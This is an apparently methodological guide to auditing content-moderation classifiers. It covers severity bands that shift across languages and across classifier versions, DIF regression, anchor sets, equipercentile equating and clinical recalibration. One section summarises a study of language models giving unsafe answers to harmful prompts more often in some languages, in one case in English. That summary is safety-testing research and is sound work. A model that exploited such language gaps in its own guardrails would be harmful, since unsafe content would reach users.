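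The meaning of "equal thresholds" also depends on whether the intercepts are free. If bands start at 1, 2 and 3 in English and at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 in Thai, the spacing is the same, so a model with free intercepts can treat the thresholds as equal and put the whole shift into the Thai intercept. An auditor who stopped there would pass a classifier that rates every Thai text too harshly. *Psychometric properties of the symptom and nutrition assessment questionnaire* (2026) follows a sequence that avoids this: thresholds, then loadings, then intercepts.

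There is no perfect rule for how much worse the fit can get. The usual significance test is often too strict with large samples. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a common alternative, accepting a step if the comparative fit index (a measure of fit where 1 is best) falls by no more than about 0.01. Researchers developed that rule for continuous ratings. The index also measures the fit of the whole model, so one misplaced threshold among many ratings might barely change it. If the developer blocks medium and above, the auditor should estimate how much the threshold between low and medium differs across languages and give a confidence interval for the difference.

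### A simpler test with regression

When the auditor already has a good measure of each text's severity, a regression is enough. It tests for differential item functioning (DIF), which is a failure of invariance in a single item: it behaves differently across groups that are equal on the thing measured. Here the "item" is the classifier's band and the groups are languages. The method for ordered ratings comes largely from Zumbo (1999), in *A Handbook on the Theory and Methods of Differential Item Functioning (DIF)*, and Choi, Gibbons and Crane (2011), in *lordif*, provide free software for it. The full regression is

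$$\log\frac{P(\text{band } k \text{ or higher})}{P(\text{below band } k)} = \alpha_k + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 SG$$

where *S* is severity and *G* is 0 for English and 1 for Thai. The auditor fits it three times:

1. With severity only.
2. With language added. If the fit improves significantly, one language gets higher bands at the same severity. This is uniform DIF.
3. With the product of severity and language added. If the fit improves again, the size of the gap depends on severity, which is non-uniform DIF.

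For each comparison, the auditor doubles the gain in log-likelihood. With two languages, a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose bilingual raters have scored translated texts from 0 to 4, and the regression gives *α* = −6 for medium, *β*₁ = 2, *β*₂ = 1 and *β*₃ = 0. The chance of a medium or high rating is then:

| True severity | English | Thai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
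| 2 | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 73% |
| 4 | 88% | 95% |

An English text has a 50% chance of being rated "medium" at a severity of 3, but a Thai text has the same chance at 2.5. The difference is *β*₂/*β*₁, or half a point on the raters' scale, so Thai users get "medium" for milder texts than English users do.

This regression assumes that language shifts every band by the same amount. That assumption is reasonable if the classifier gives all Thai texts somewhat higher scores. It is wrong for the earlier example, in which only medium started too soon, because a single *β*₂ would average that shift with two thresholds that hadn't moved. The auditor should also run a yes-or-no regression for "medium or above", or for whichever bands the developer blocks.

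The two versions of a text aren't independent either, and the ordinary significance test assumes they are. For the blocking rule, the auditor can count the pairs in which the filter blocks one version and allows the other. If it blocks only the Thai version in 70 pairs and only the English one in 30, McNemar's test gives (70 − 30)²/(70 + 30) = 16, well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. As with paired comparisons of severity, about 50 pairs with different results are enough to detect a 70–30 split. If a quarter of the texts get different results, the auditor needs to translate about 200.

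### How large a difference matters

With enough texts, almost any difference between languages is statistically significant. Suppose the filter gives different results for 2,000 of 20,000 pairs, blocking only the Thai version in 1,050 of them and only the English version in 950. This difference is statistically significant, but the blocking rates differ by only half a percentage point.

Statisticians have proposed several measures of the size of DIF but don't agree much on the cutoffs. As Choi and colleagues recount, Zumbo suggested measuring how much the language terms improve the fit, with values below 0.13 counting as negligible and above 0.26 as large. Later studies found that those limits missed too much DIF. Another measure is how much *β*₁ changes when language is added to the regression. Researchers first treated a 10% change as meaningful, then 5% and even 1%. The lordif software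 instead simulates many datasets without DIF and sets the limit at a value rarely exceeded by chance, which controls false alarms but doesn't show whether a difference matters.

For a filter, the difference in blocking rates at a given severity is easier to interpret than a fit statistic. In the Thai example, the difference is 3 percentage points at a severity of 1 and 23 at a severity of 3. A developer can decide whether a 23-point difference is acceptable, but few could decide whether a fit statistic is.

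### Choosing anchors

Questionnaire researchers rarely have an outside measure of what they are testing, so they estimate it from the same answers. For harm bands, this can hide the main problem, which is a shift across a whole language. If a classifier rates every Thai text half a band too high, an auditor who estimates severity from the classifier's ratings will conclude that the Thai texts are more harmful and that each one is rated normally. Only texts whose ratings shift more or less than the others will show up as DIF.

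The remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of labelled items that the auditor scores under every condition to compare the scales. Here the anchors are texts with the same severity in both languages. People who speak both languages well should rate both versions without seeing the classifier's bands. Using separate raters for each language could introduce differences between countries in perceived severity, which the auditor might then attribute to the classifier.

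Researchers without such ratings often use the data to choose the anchors. They remove items with DIF, estimate the scale again and repeat until the list of DIF items stops changing. Choi and colleagues prefer to keep those items but give them separate values in each group, so that a good item wrongly flagged early on stays in the scale.

Removing items failed outright for Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, who studied which harmful prompts language models refuse in ten languages. Once they had excluded prompts that nearly every model refused or nearly every model answered, no prompt passed in all ten. They settled for the 40 prompts, out of 315, that differed least between English and the other languages. They then tested this method on simulated data where they knew which prompts shifted:

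| Prompts that really shift | Bad anchors, if shifts go both ways equally | Bad anchors, if all shifts go the same way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 40% | 2% | 34% |
| 50% | 4% | 60% |

The method works very well when the shifts balance out. When half the prompts shift in one direction, it picks bad anchors more often than the 50% expected from random choice. A classifier that rates many Thai texts too high causes this kind of one-directional shift, so the auditor should choose anchors by human judgement before seeing any ratings. Plain threats of violence probably make better anchors than slurs or drug slang.

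### When the translation is at fault

A bad translation can make a classifier look biased. Zhang and colleagues found a prompt about hot-wiring a car that had been translated as warming a car, and one about drugging a drink that had been translated as stealing a drink. A classifier is right to give these milder versions a lower band. The prompts came from MultiJail, a dataset its creators describe as natively translated. Even so, native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked.

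Even so, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much prompts shifted between languages. Bad translations mattered mostly for a few extreme cases. Native speakers examined 30 prompts with perfect translations and extreme shifts, and found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12. Some mentioned American slurs or institutions, while others sounded less threatening in the other language. An auditor can catch both bad translations and these gaps by having raters score the severity of each translation separately. If the raters score the Thai version of a prompt lower than the English one, a lower band for the Thai version is not evidence against the classifier.

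Translated texts also leave out much of what people write, such as local slang and insults with no English equivalent. The auditor should add texts by native speakers, with severity ratings from bilingual people, and report the results for these texts separately.

### Why this doesn't work for harm categories

The test requires rating the same item under both conditions. A death threat can be translated into Thai and rated again, but it can't be translated into fraud, so the test doesn't work across categories. Rating the same text for both hate and self-harm doesn't help, because the two ratings measure different things. Without shared items as anchors, a stricter classifier can't be told apart from milder content. Comparing categories requires another link, such as people's judgements of which of two texts is worse.

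Zhang and colleagues found that language models that refuse one type of harmful request generally refuse the others, so a single factor describes most of the differences between models. The evidence was strong on the MultiJail dataset, where the first factor was 7.4 times as large as the second, but borderline on XSafety, where the ratio was 3.3, just above the researchers' minimum of 3. This result is at most the first step of the invariance test, because models can be consistently cautious or careless across topics even if "medium" starts at a much milder point for hate than for weapons.

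### What vendors say about languages

Microsoft says it has specifically trained and tested its content safety models in eight languages: English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in others and advises customers to do their own testing. Elsewhere Microsoft says it trained the models on more than 100 languages, but training on a language doesn't show that the ratings are reliable in it. A developer with Thai users, for example, gets a severity level for every text even though Thai isn't among the eight languages.

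OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports a test in 40 languages. The new model beat its predecessor in 98% of them and improved by 42% overall. The largest gains were 6.4-fold in Telugu, 5.6-fold in Bengali and 4.6-fold in Marathi. In Spanish, German, Chinese and several other languages, the new model did better than the old one did in English.

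The measure was AUPRC, which can't exceed 1, so a 6.4-fold gain means the old model scored below 0.16 in Telugu, too low for its ratings there to be much use. But AUPRC only measures ranking, so the new model could still give Telugu texts much lower scores than their English equivalents. OpenAI describes the new scores as calibrated, but the announcement has no calibration figures by language.

In *Toxic Bias*, an independent audit of Google's Perspective API, Nogara and colleagues (2023) found that the API gave German text higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, even when they compared translations of the same content. They estimated that a fixed cut-off would lead to moderation of about four times as many tweets in German as in English. Ranking measures miss this kind of shift. The Thai example illustrates the same problem, but the audit found it in real data and in a language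 that vendors generally consider well supported.

### One confidence threshold in 51 languages

The most thorough recent study of a fixed threshold covers voice assistant requests rather than harm. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three services that choose from a list of options and give each a probability. The services had to identify what a user wanted, such as setting an alarm. If the top option had a probability of at least 0.9, the system handled the request automatically. Otherwise, it passed the request to a person. The researchers sent every service the same 1,000 requests in 51 languages.

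| Service | English handled automatically | Swahili | Javanese | English lead when both answers are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's gpt-6-luna | 59% | 36% | 27% | 11.2 points |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 75% | 41% | 47% | 11.7 points |
| Perplexity Decider | 78% | 48% | 55% | 8.6 points |

The last column averages over all 50 other languages and counts only requests that the service got right in both versions. Every language scored lower than English on every service. For "hey siri what's the time", gpt-6-luna chose the right option in all three languages above, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

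On gpt-6-luna, the share of requests handled automatically was up to 32 points lower in other languages than in English, yet no language's expected calibration error (ECE) differed from English's by more than 1.8 points. A service can be well calibrated in two languages and still be much less certain in one of them, so an auditor who compares only ECE across languages could miss a large difference in how many texts reach the top band.

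The threshold that would keep errors at 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages, with English at 0.52. These figures come from an exploratory test of one service with 150 requests per language, so each threshold depends on only about three to six wrong answers. In the larger study, fitting a separate threshold to each language still left English ahead by 17 to 19 points on average. Languages with equal error rates among handled requests were still treated unequally, similar to the way equal observed rates and equal false-positive rates conflict across harm categories.

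Yao and colleagues also used 622 requests that native speakers had written in 16 African languages, together with human translations into English. When both answers were correct, the services handled the English translations automatically 25 to 33 percentage points more often than the originals, so awkward translations can't be the whole explanation.

If harm classifiers behave similarly, scores in such languages will move towards the middle. Violations that would be rated high in English will be rated medium or low, and harmless texts that would be rated negligible will be rated low. This would appear as a lower loading in the invariance model and as non-uniform DIF in the regression. A rule that blocks only high ratings would then miss more violations in Swahili, while a rule that blocks low ratings and above would remove more harmless texts.

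Machine translation into English before classification cut the services' gap at the 0.9 threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. This is an attractive fix for voice commands, but it is riskier for harmful content, because mistranslating "hot-wiring a car" as "warming a car" would hide the violation from the classifier.

### Refusals in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues come closer to the subject of harm, but they measured whether language models refuse harmful requests, not how a classifier rates text. They tested 61 configurations from five model families and collected 1.9 million responses. Their model is

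$$\log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} = a_i\left[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + g_{iL})\right]$$

Here *θ* is how safe model *j* is in general, and *δ* adjusts that for language *L*. The opposing terms are *β*, how hard prompt *i* is to refuse in English; *γ*, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole; and *g*, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, which is the DIF. The factor *a* is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

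Separating *γ* from *g* is useful for an audit because a large *γ* would suggest one correction for the whole language, while a few large values of *g* would suggest looking at particular prompts or topics. The largest values of *g* were mostly in lower-resource languages and for requests about physical harms such as theft and weapons. After adjusting for each language's overall effect, 44% of non-anchor prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

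Yet 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe responses most often in English. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. The researchers found that failure to understand the Bengali explained little of this difference. The 22 aren't independent, because the 61 configurations are 16 models with up to four sampling settings each, and the 22 include all 16 Grok configurations. With one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were least safe in English, about the same proportion. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that models are safest in English.

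Another language model, GPT-5.2, graded the responses from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues reduced the grades to safe or unsafe. They also tried an analysis with all five grades, but most responses got a 1 or a 5, and the extra detail hardly changed how the language models ranked. Even this large study can't show whether a middle level such as "medium" means the same across languages.

### DIF in mathematics questions

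How harmful a text is depends on culture, so some differential item functioning (DIF) is to be expected. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that it was common even in school mathematics. They gave 102 language models the same 250 word problems in 11 languages and compared how hard each problem was in English and in translation, after correcting for the overall difficulty of the language. Depending on the language, 34% to 63% of the problems they tested had significant DIF, and the average was 48%. On a general knowledge benchmark, the average across languages was 32%, but the figure for Swahili was 69%.

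The shifts were large as well as common. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model that would otherwise get the question right half the time. For questions with significant DIF, the average change was about 38 points.

These figures measure whether fairly small models (under 20 billion parameters) answer correctly, so they aren't an estimate of DIF in harm ratings. Dhar and colleagues also used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages as anchors, which could be unreliable if most shifts were in one direction. Still, if translation changes the difficulty of arithmetic problems this much, an auditor would need good evidence before treating a set of translated insults as equivalent.

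### Whether invariance is necessary at all

Leitgöb and colleagues take the standard view that comparisons without invariance risk mistaking a measurement artifact for a real difference. Welzel and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, arguing that national averages on values can fail the tests and still be meaningful because they predict the outcomes such values should predict. Meuleman and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research* that a strong link to an outside outcome doesn't prove the averages are free of bias.

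Welzel's side has a point about probability bands. The outside outcome is whether careful labellers find a violation. If 30% of medium texts are violations in both Thai and English, the bands work for a review queue, and no factor model is needed. But a correlation with an outcome isn't enough, because it can stay the same when every Thai score rises and the filter blocks more Thai texts. Meuleman's side is right about anything that depends on a fixed cut-point.

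Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) object for a different reason in *Why Full, Partial, or Approximate Measurement Invariance Are Not a Prerequisite for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*. When some items fail the test, researchers often let those items differ between groups and use the rest to compare the groups. Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that this effectively removes the failing items from the comparison and so changes what is being compared.

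A band audit can easily miss a difference between languages if it excludes the texts that the filter treats differently. Suppose 70% of texts in both English and Thai use plain language, and the filter blocks 40% of these in each language. The other 30% contain slang, and the filter blocks 40% of these in English and 80% in Thai. An auditor who excludes the slang as "non-invariant" will find no difference, even though the filter blocks 52% of all Thai texts and 40% of all English texts. Auditors should use anchors to fix the scale, but compare blocking rates across everything people write.

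Exact equality is also a demanding standard for a service that covers 50 languages, and nearly every classifier would fail it. Leitgöb and colleagues describe newer methods that require less. One allows small differences in every threshold and loading. Another, called alignment, assumes that most thresholds and loadings are equal and a few are not. Both are more realistic, but neither establishes how much difference is tolerable, which depends on the blocking setting. If a developer blocks medium and above, the start of medium has to match closely across languages, but the start of high could differ between Thai and English without changing which texts the filter blocks.

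## Checking bands after a new classifier version

Two versions of a classifier can rate exactly the same texts, whereas an auditor who compares bands in Thai and English has to rely on translations. Any difference between the two versions' bands therefore comes from the classifier. It can be hard to get ratings from both versions, because vendors don't always announce an update or keep the old version running.

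### What vendors say about updates

Google's adjustable filters have no version numbers of their own, but Google makes the clearest commitment about when they change. It does not change the filter for models it has already released, but may change it for future ones. Developers can therefore expect the bands to stay the same until they switch to a newer Gemini model. An upgrade may bring a new filter and a new chat model at the same time, and either could change the share of responses that the filter blocks.

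Separating the two is awkward because the filter rates what the model writes, so the developer would have to make the new model reproduce old texts. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) used this method to study refusals in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, telling chat models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and would presumably be much higher for threats. Google's separate text moderation service looks easier to audit. According to Google Cloud's *Version history*, a July 2024 release added a model version field to its requests.

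When OpenAI launched its current moderation model in September 2024, it promised scores that would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". That promise seems untested, because OpenAI was still documenting the same model in June 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI was still warning developers that policies built on its scores "may need recalibration over time".

*Bye Bye Perspective API* criticises OpenAI for offering the model under a single "latest" name, because the model behind that name can change. Developers can avoid this by requesting the dated version, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`. OpenAI's older text-only model seems to have been stable. In summer 2025, Dai and colleagues got outputs from it that matched records they date to July 2024.

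Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a formal commitment. According to a reply in its support forum thread *updates to content filtering*, the content filter has no public changelog and Microsoft can tune the classifiers without changing the API version.

In another thread on the forum, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a developer at LG reported that the filter had been blocking a Korean request for the latest IT news as high-severity violence but now rated it low, although nobody had changed the settings. The developer asked whether this was an improvement, a loss of sensitivity or a temporary fault. Microsoft's reply discussed the filter settings but didn't confirm or deny a change to the classifier. Low is a more accurate rating for a question about IT news, but one example can't show whether the filter also became more lenient with real threats.

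### Rescoring 100,000 sentences

The clearest measured case is Google's Perspective API. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. Its creators had scored web text with Perspective before September 2020 and picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range. In February 2023, the same sentences got very different scores:

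| Toxicity score | Sentences, 2020 | Sentences, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

If "high" had started at 0.75, it would have lost almost four-fifths of its sentences without anyone moving the cut-point.

The dataset also has separate scores for the opening part of each sentence, which researchers give to a language model as a prompt. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% reduction, but the reduction calculated from their counts is 46%. About 10,000 prompts dropped below 0.5 and 232 rose above it, which is consistent with 46%.

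Perspective also scores attributes such as threat and profanity, and their scores shifted by different amounts, so a developer who corrected every attribute by the same amount would have got most of them wrong. The researchers measured each shift by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest average distance the scores would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. It was 0.189 for threat, 0.153 for severe toxicity, 0.097 for toxicity, 0.093 for profanity and 0.046 for flirtation.

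The update also affected HELM, a leaderboard that compared 37 language models, partly by how often Perspective rated their output as toxic. HELM's maintainers had scored each model's output when they added the model, so the leaderboard mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output in April 2023, when the leaderboard was about six months old. Thirteen models got a different result and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place.

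The researchers found no announcement that would explain changes this large. Perspective's maintainers had warned that they couldn't notify users of every update.

### How the choice of texts can exaggerate a shift

The figures for RealToxicityPrompts probably overstate how much stricter the old version was on ordinary text. RealToxicityPrompts chose its sentences by their scores from the old version, so it contains an unusually large share of that version's mistakes.

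Suppose 100,000 sentences include 2,000 toxic ones, and the old version rates 80% of the toxic sentences and 1% of the others as high. It then rates 1,600 toxic and 980 harmless sentences as high, or 2,580 in total. The new version has the same error rates, but its mistakes are independent of the old version's. It also rates 2,580 sentences as high, but these include only 80% of the 1,600 and 1% of the 980, or about 1,290 of the sentences the old version rated high. An auditor who had built an anchor set from the old version's high ratings would find that half of the set was no longer rated high, although the new version is as strict as the old one.

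Some of the largest drops in the real data look like corrected mistakes. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the start of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Many of the largest rises were for sentences with compound swear words that the old version had apparently missed.

Selection can't explain everything, though. HELM's maintainers didn't select the models' output by its score, yet the share of text-curie-001's output rated toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Perspective did become more lenient, but probably by less than the fall in the top quarter suggests.

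### Rescoring studies since 2023

Auditors can repeat the Perspective test only until 31 December 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. The announcement offers no direct help with moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* provides Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so auditors can still compare a successor with the archived scores.

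The closest recent study of moderation tools seems to be Becker, Jongen and colleagues' *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026). They reran hate speech detectors on about 7,800 LLM-written texts that another team had already labelled and scored. Perspective's F1 was 0.819, compared with 0.821 in the original study. OpenAI's current moderation model and its predecessor both scored 0.838.

These results don't show that a fixed cut-off still works, because Becker and colleagues chose a new cut-off for each detector, the one that gave the best F1. For OpenAI's older model, the new cut-off was much higher than the one the original team had used. Halving every score would change neither the best F1 nor the AUPRC.

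The new cut-offs also seem to have made Perspective wrongly flag many texts about gay people. It correctly flagged 87 of these texts as hate speech but wrongly flagged 508 others, including friendly remarks. This problem didn't appear in the original team's results, and Becker and colleagues suspect that their own cut-offs caused it.

There is more evidence on language models that grade other kinds of text. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. Grades shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Shifts can be up or down, although more capable models tend to flag hate speech less readily.

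### The band-to-band transition table

To check an update, the auditor scores the same texts with both versions and counts how many move from each band to each of the others. Scoring a text takes much less work than labelling it, so it makes sense to score a large random sample of stored traffic and label only part of it. Random sampling also avoids the selection problem.

The table below uses invented numbers for 10,000 texts. Each of the old version's bands contains the same number of texts as in the earlier example with a 2% base rate.

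| Old band | New: negligible | New: low | New: medium | New: high | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 8,910 | 70 | 15 | 5 | 9,000 |
| Low | 330 | 220 | 45 | 5 | 600 |
| Medium | 40 | 130 | 110 | 20 | 300 |
| High | 5 | 10 | 35 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 9,285 | 430 | 205 | 80 | 10,000 |

The two versions gave the same band to 93% of the texts, but nearly all of those were texts that both rated negligible. Of the 1,000 texts that the old version rated low or above, the new version gave only 380 the same band.

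For a developer who blocks texts rated medium and above, the old version blocks 400 texts and the new one blocks 285. The total falls by 115, but the decision changes for 255 texts, because the new version lets through 185 that the old one blocked and blocks 70 that the old one let through.

The auditor should then make the same table for each category and language. If 60 of the 70 newly blocked texts are Thai, Thai users have a problem that the overall table doesn't show. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports a similar effect when the traffic, not the classifier, changes. In a set of news-site comments, an overall measure of change stayed below its alarm level while the rate of identity attacks rose by about 3 percentage points.

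The next step is to label the 255 texts that changed sides, without showing the labellers either version's band. The other texts don't affect which version is better at this setting, because both versions block them or both allow them. Suppose 20 of the 185 newly allowed texts are violations, as are 30 of the 70 newly blocked ones. The update is then a clear improvement for this developer, because the new version catches 162 violations, up from 152 in the earlier example, and blocks 123 harmless texts, down from 248.

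These 255 labels are enough to choose between the versions. To find the observed rate in each new band, the auditor also needs labels for a sample of the texts that stayed in the same band.

### Ruling out other causes

If the classifier is a language model that generates its verdict as text, the auditor should first score the texts twice with the same version. Some texts may change band by chance between the two runs, so the auditor should attribute only the changes beyond that number to the update.

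The software around the model can also change. *QuantiBias* (2026) describes a Gemini model that judged whether answers endorsed a biased statement. When the researchers rescored 150 answers a day later, the model changed 24 of the 75 "endorse" labels to other labels and changed none to "endorse". The likely cause was the command-line program they used to call the model, which had updated itself and was adding about 520 tokens before their prompt. For a guard model, the auditor should therefore record the full prompt and the software version as well as the model's name.

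### Equating by percentile

If the new version gives generally lower scores, the developer may want to know which new score corresponds to the old cut-point. The simplest way to find it is equipercentile equating, which matches scores that the same share of texts fall below:

$$x_{\text{new}} = G^{-1}\bigl(F(x_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of texts that the old version scores below *x*, and *G* is the same for the new version.

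In the Perspective data, for example, a quarter of the sentences scored 0.75 or more in 2020. In 2023, the same share (19,719 + 5,228 = 24,947 sentences) scored 0.5 or more. An old score of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a new score of about 0.5, and an old 0.5 to a new score just above 0.25. These equivalents hold only for this set of sentences. On ordinary text, which contains fewer of the old version's mistakes, the right adjustment would probably be smaller.

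The 10,000 texts in the transition table are a better basis, because they are a random sample of the developer's own traffic. Suppose medium started at 0.40 in the old version, and 4% of texts scored at least that much. The new version's scores are distributed like this:

| New score | Share of texts at or above it |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 5.8% |
| 0.30 | 4.6% |
| 0.35 | 3.6% |
| 0.40 | 2.85% |

The 4% point lies 0.6 of the way from 0.30 (4.6%) to 0.35 (3.6%), so the equated cut-point is 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.33. With 10,000 texts, the range from sampling error is about 0.31 to 0.35. With 1,000 texts, it would be about 0.28 to 0.40, and the auditor couldn't be sure that the cut-point needed to move at all.

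This method requires scores. A developer who can adjust only the blocking setting can't get close to 4% in this example, because the new version rates 2.85% of texts medium or above and 7.15% low or above.

Stating the desired rate in a guard model's prompt may not produce that rate. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested two versions of Claude Opus by telling them that about 30% of submitted papers are accepted and asking them to rate 24 papers accordingly. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

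### When equating undoes an improvement

Equating preserves how much the filter flags, not what it flags. In the example, the new version blocked fewer texts because it made fewer mistakes. An auditor who saw only the totals would notice a fall from 400 to 285, conclude that the classifier had become too lenient and lower the cut-point to 0.33. That would block another 115 texts. If 12 of them are violations, the results are:

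| Version and cut-point | Blocked | Violations caught | Harmless texts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old, 0.40 | 400 | 152 | 248 |
| New, 0.40 | 285 | 162 | 123 |
| New, 0.33 (equated) | 400 | 174 | 226 |

Equating catches 12 more violations but blocks 103 more harmless texts. That might be worthwhile for weapons instructions but probably not for mild insults. The percentiles can't settle this, because they don't show which texts are violations.

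Equating makes sense when the number of texts flagged is what matters, as with a review team that can read 400 texts a day. It can also serve as a stopgap until the labels arrive. If the band is meant to represent an observed rate, the developer should recalibrate against labels instead.

### When the new version ranks texts differently

Equating also assumes that both versions put texts in roughly the same order. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with models that score research proposals, and found three quite different kinds of change:

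- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6.** The new version was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. A single conversion could correct most of the shift in the average, but a straight-line conversion accounted for less than 8% of the differences in how far individual proposals moved.
- **Gemma 3 to 4.** The new version was stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. Moving every score in the same direction can't correct that.
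- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2.** The new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different and relevant explanation for each. Equating is pointless here, because no cut-point can separate texts with identical scores.

In the Mistral case, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed after the update. About 45% changed when the same version scored the proposals twice, so the update accounted for only about 14 percentage points.

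Zhang and Yang recommend checking for these problems before using a new version, which takes about 200 scoring calls. If the scores have bunched together, they advise against deploying it. Their warning sign for bunching is that more than half of the items get the same score. Ordinary moderation traffic would constantly trigger false alarms, because most texts are harmless and score close to zero, so the check needs texts from the whole range of severity. If the order of the items has changed by more than the usual noise, they recommend rescoring the old items or staying with the old version. A conversion is enough only if the scores have simply shifted.

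Even a suitable conversion may remove only part of the disagreement between versions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put 33% of proposals on different sides of the cut-off, and a conversion based on 48 anchor proposals reduced this to 19%.

### How large the anchor set should be

A small anchor set can detect a shift in the average. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change required about 100. Detecting changes in blocking decisions takes many more texts, because most texts are not close to the cut-point. In the transition table, 2.55% of texts crossed the cut-point, so a random set of 20 would have a 60% chance of including none of them.

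The auditor can add more texts near the cut-point, but should weight the results to match the traffic. Special anchor sets can overstate or understate the shift between versions. Zhang and Yang found that the new Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on their anchors but by only 0.11 on the wider pool, where the difference could have been due to chance. For GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider pool.

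### Anchor sets that age or leak

An anchor set from 2024 won't contain the slang of 2026, so a new version could get worse at current slang and still give every anchor the right band. The auditor should add recent texts at each update and score them with both versions while the old one is still available. Sunkavalli lost access to one model partway through the study, when its provider restricted it as a legacy version. It is safest to store the full scores of every anchor, with the date and the exact model name, because bands alone aren't enough for equating.

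If the policy changes, the labels on the anchors also become outdated. An auditor who compares a new classifier with the old labels may count correct decisions as mistakes, so someone has to relabel the anchors first.

Replacing anchors gradually means comparing version 1 with 2, then 2 with 3, and so on, and the errors accumulate. If each comparison has an independent error of ±0.02 in the cut-point, four comparisons have a combined error of about ±0.04. Keeping some anchors permanently lets the auditor compare the latest version directly with the first.

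The longer anchors stay in use, the more likely they are to end up in a classifier's training data. The new version will then do better on the anchors than on fresh texts, and the update will look more successful than it is. The risk is greatest for public datasets, but private anchors can end up in training data too. OpenAI trains its moderation model partly on real-world data and uses active learning, which typically means labelling the texts that the model is least sure about. Those are often borderline texts, which auditors also want as anchors. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its training data includes texts that developers send to the moderation service.

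To check for leaks, the auditor can keep a second set of similar texts that no classifier has seen and score it only when a new version comes out. If the new version corrects half of the old one's mistakes on the regular anchors but only a tenth of those on the unseen texts, the regular anchors have probably leaked. The second set has then been seen, so the auditor needs a new one for the next update.

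## How clinical risk scores are recalibrated

A clinical risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have some event, such as a heart attack within ten years or death after an operation. Doctors usually turn the estimate into a band and act on that, for example by offering a drug to everyone at intermediate risk or above. Many of these scores no longer match how often the events occur, and statisticians have settled on a few standard ways to correct them. Unlike equating by percentile, these methods all start from a count of actual outcomes.

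### Scores that stopped matching outcomes

EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| Period | Average predicted risk | Actual death rate | Predicted deaths per actual death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% | 1.4 |
| End (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% | 2.7 |

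The formula didn't change in those ten years, so the average predicted risk rose only because patients had more of the risk factors it includes. Surgeons were operating on sicker patients, and fewer of them died. EuroSCORE ranked patients by risk well throughout.

Its replacement, EuroSCORE II (2012), also predicts too many deaths. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (2023) reports that quarterly deaths in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019 were between 50% and 95% of the number predicted. Researchers have since developed a EuroSCORE 3, according to *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*.

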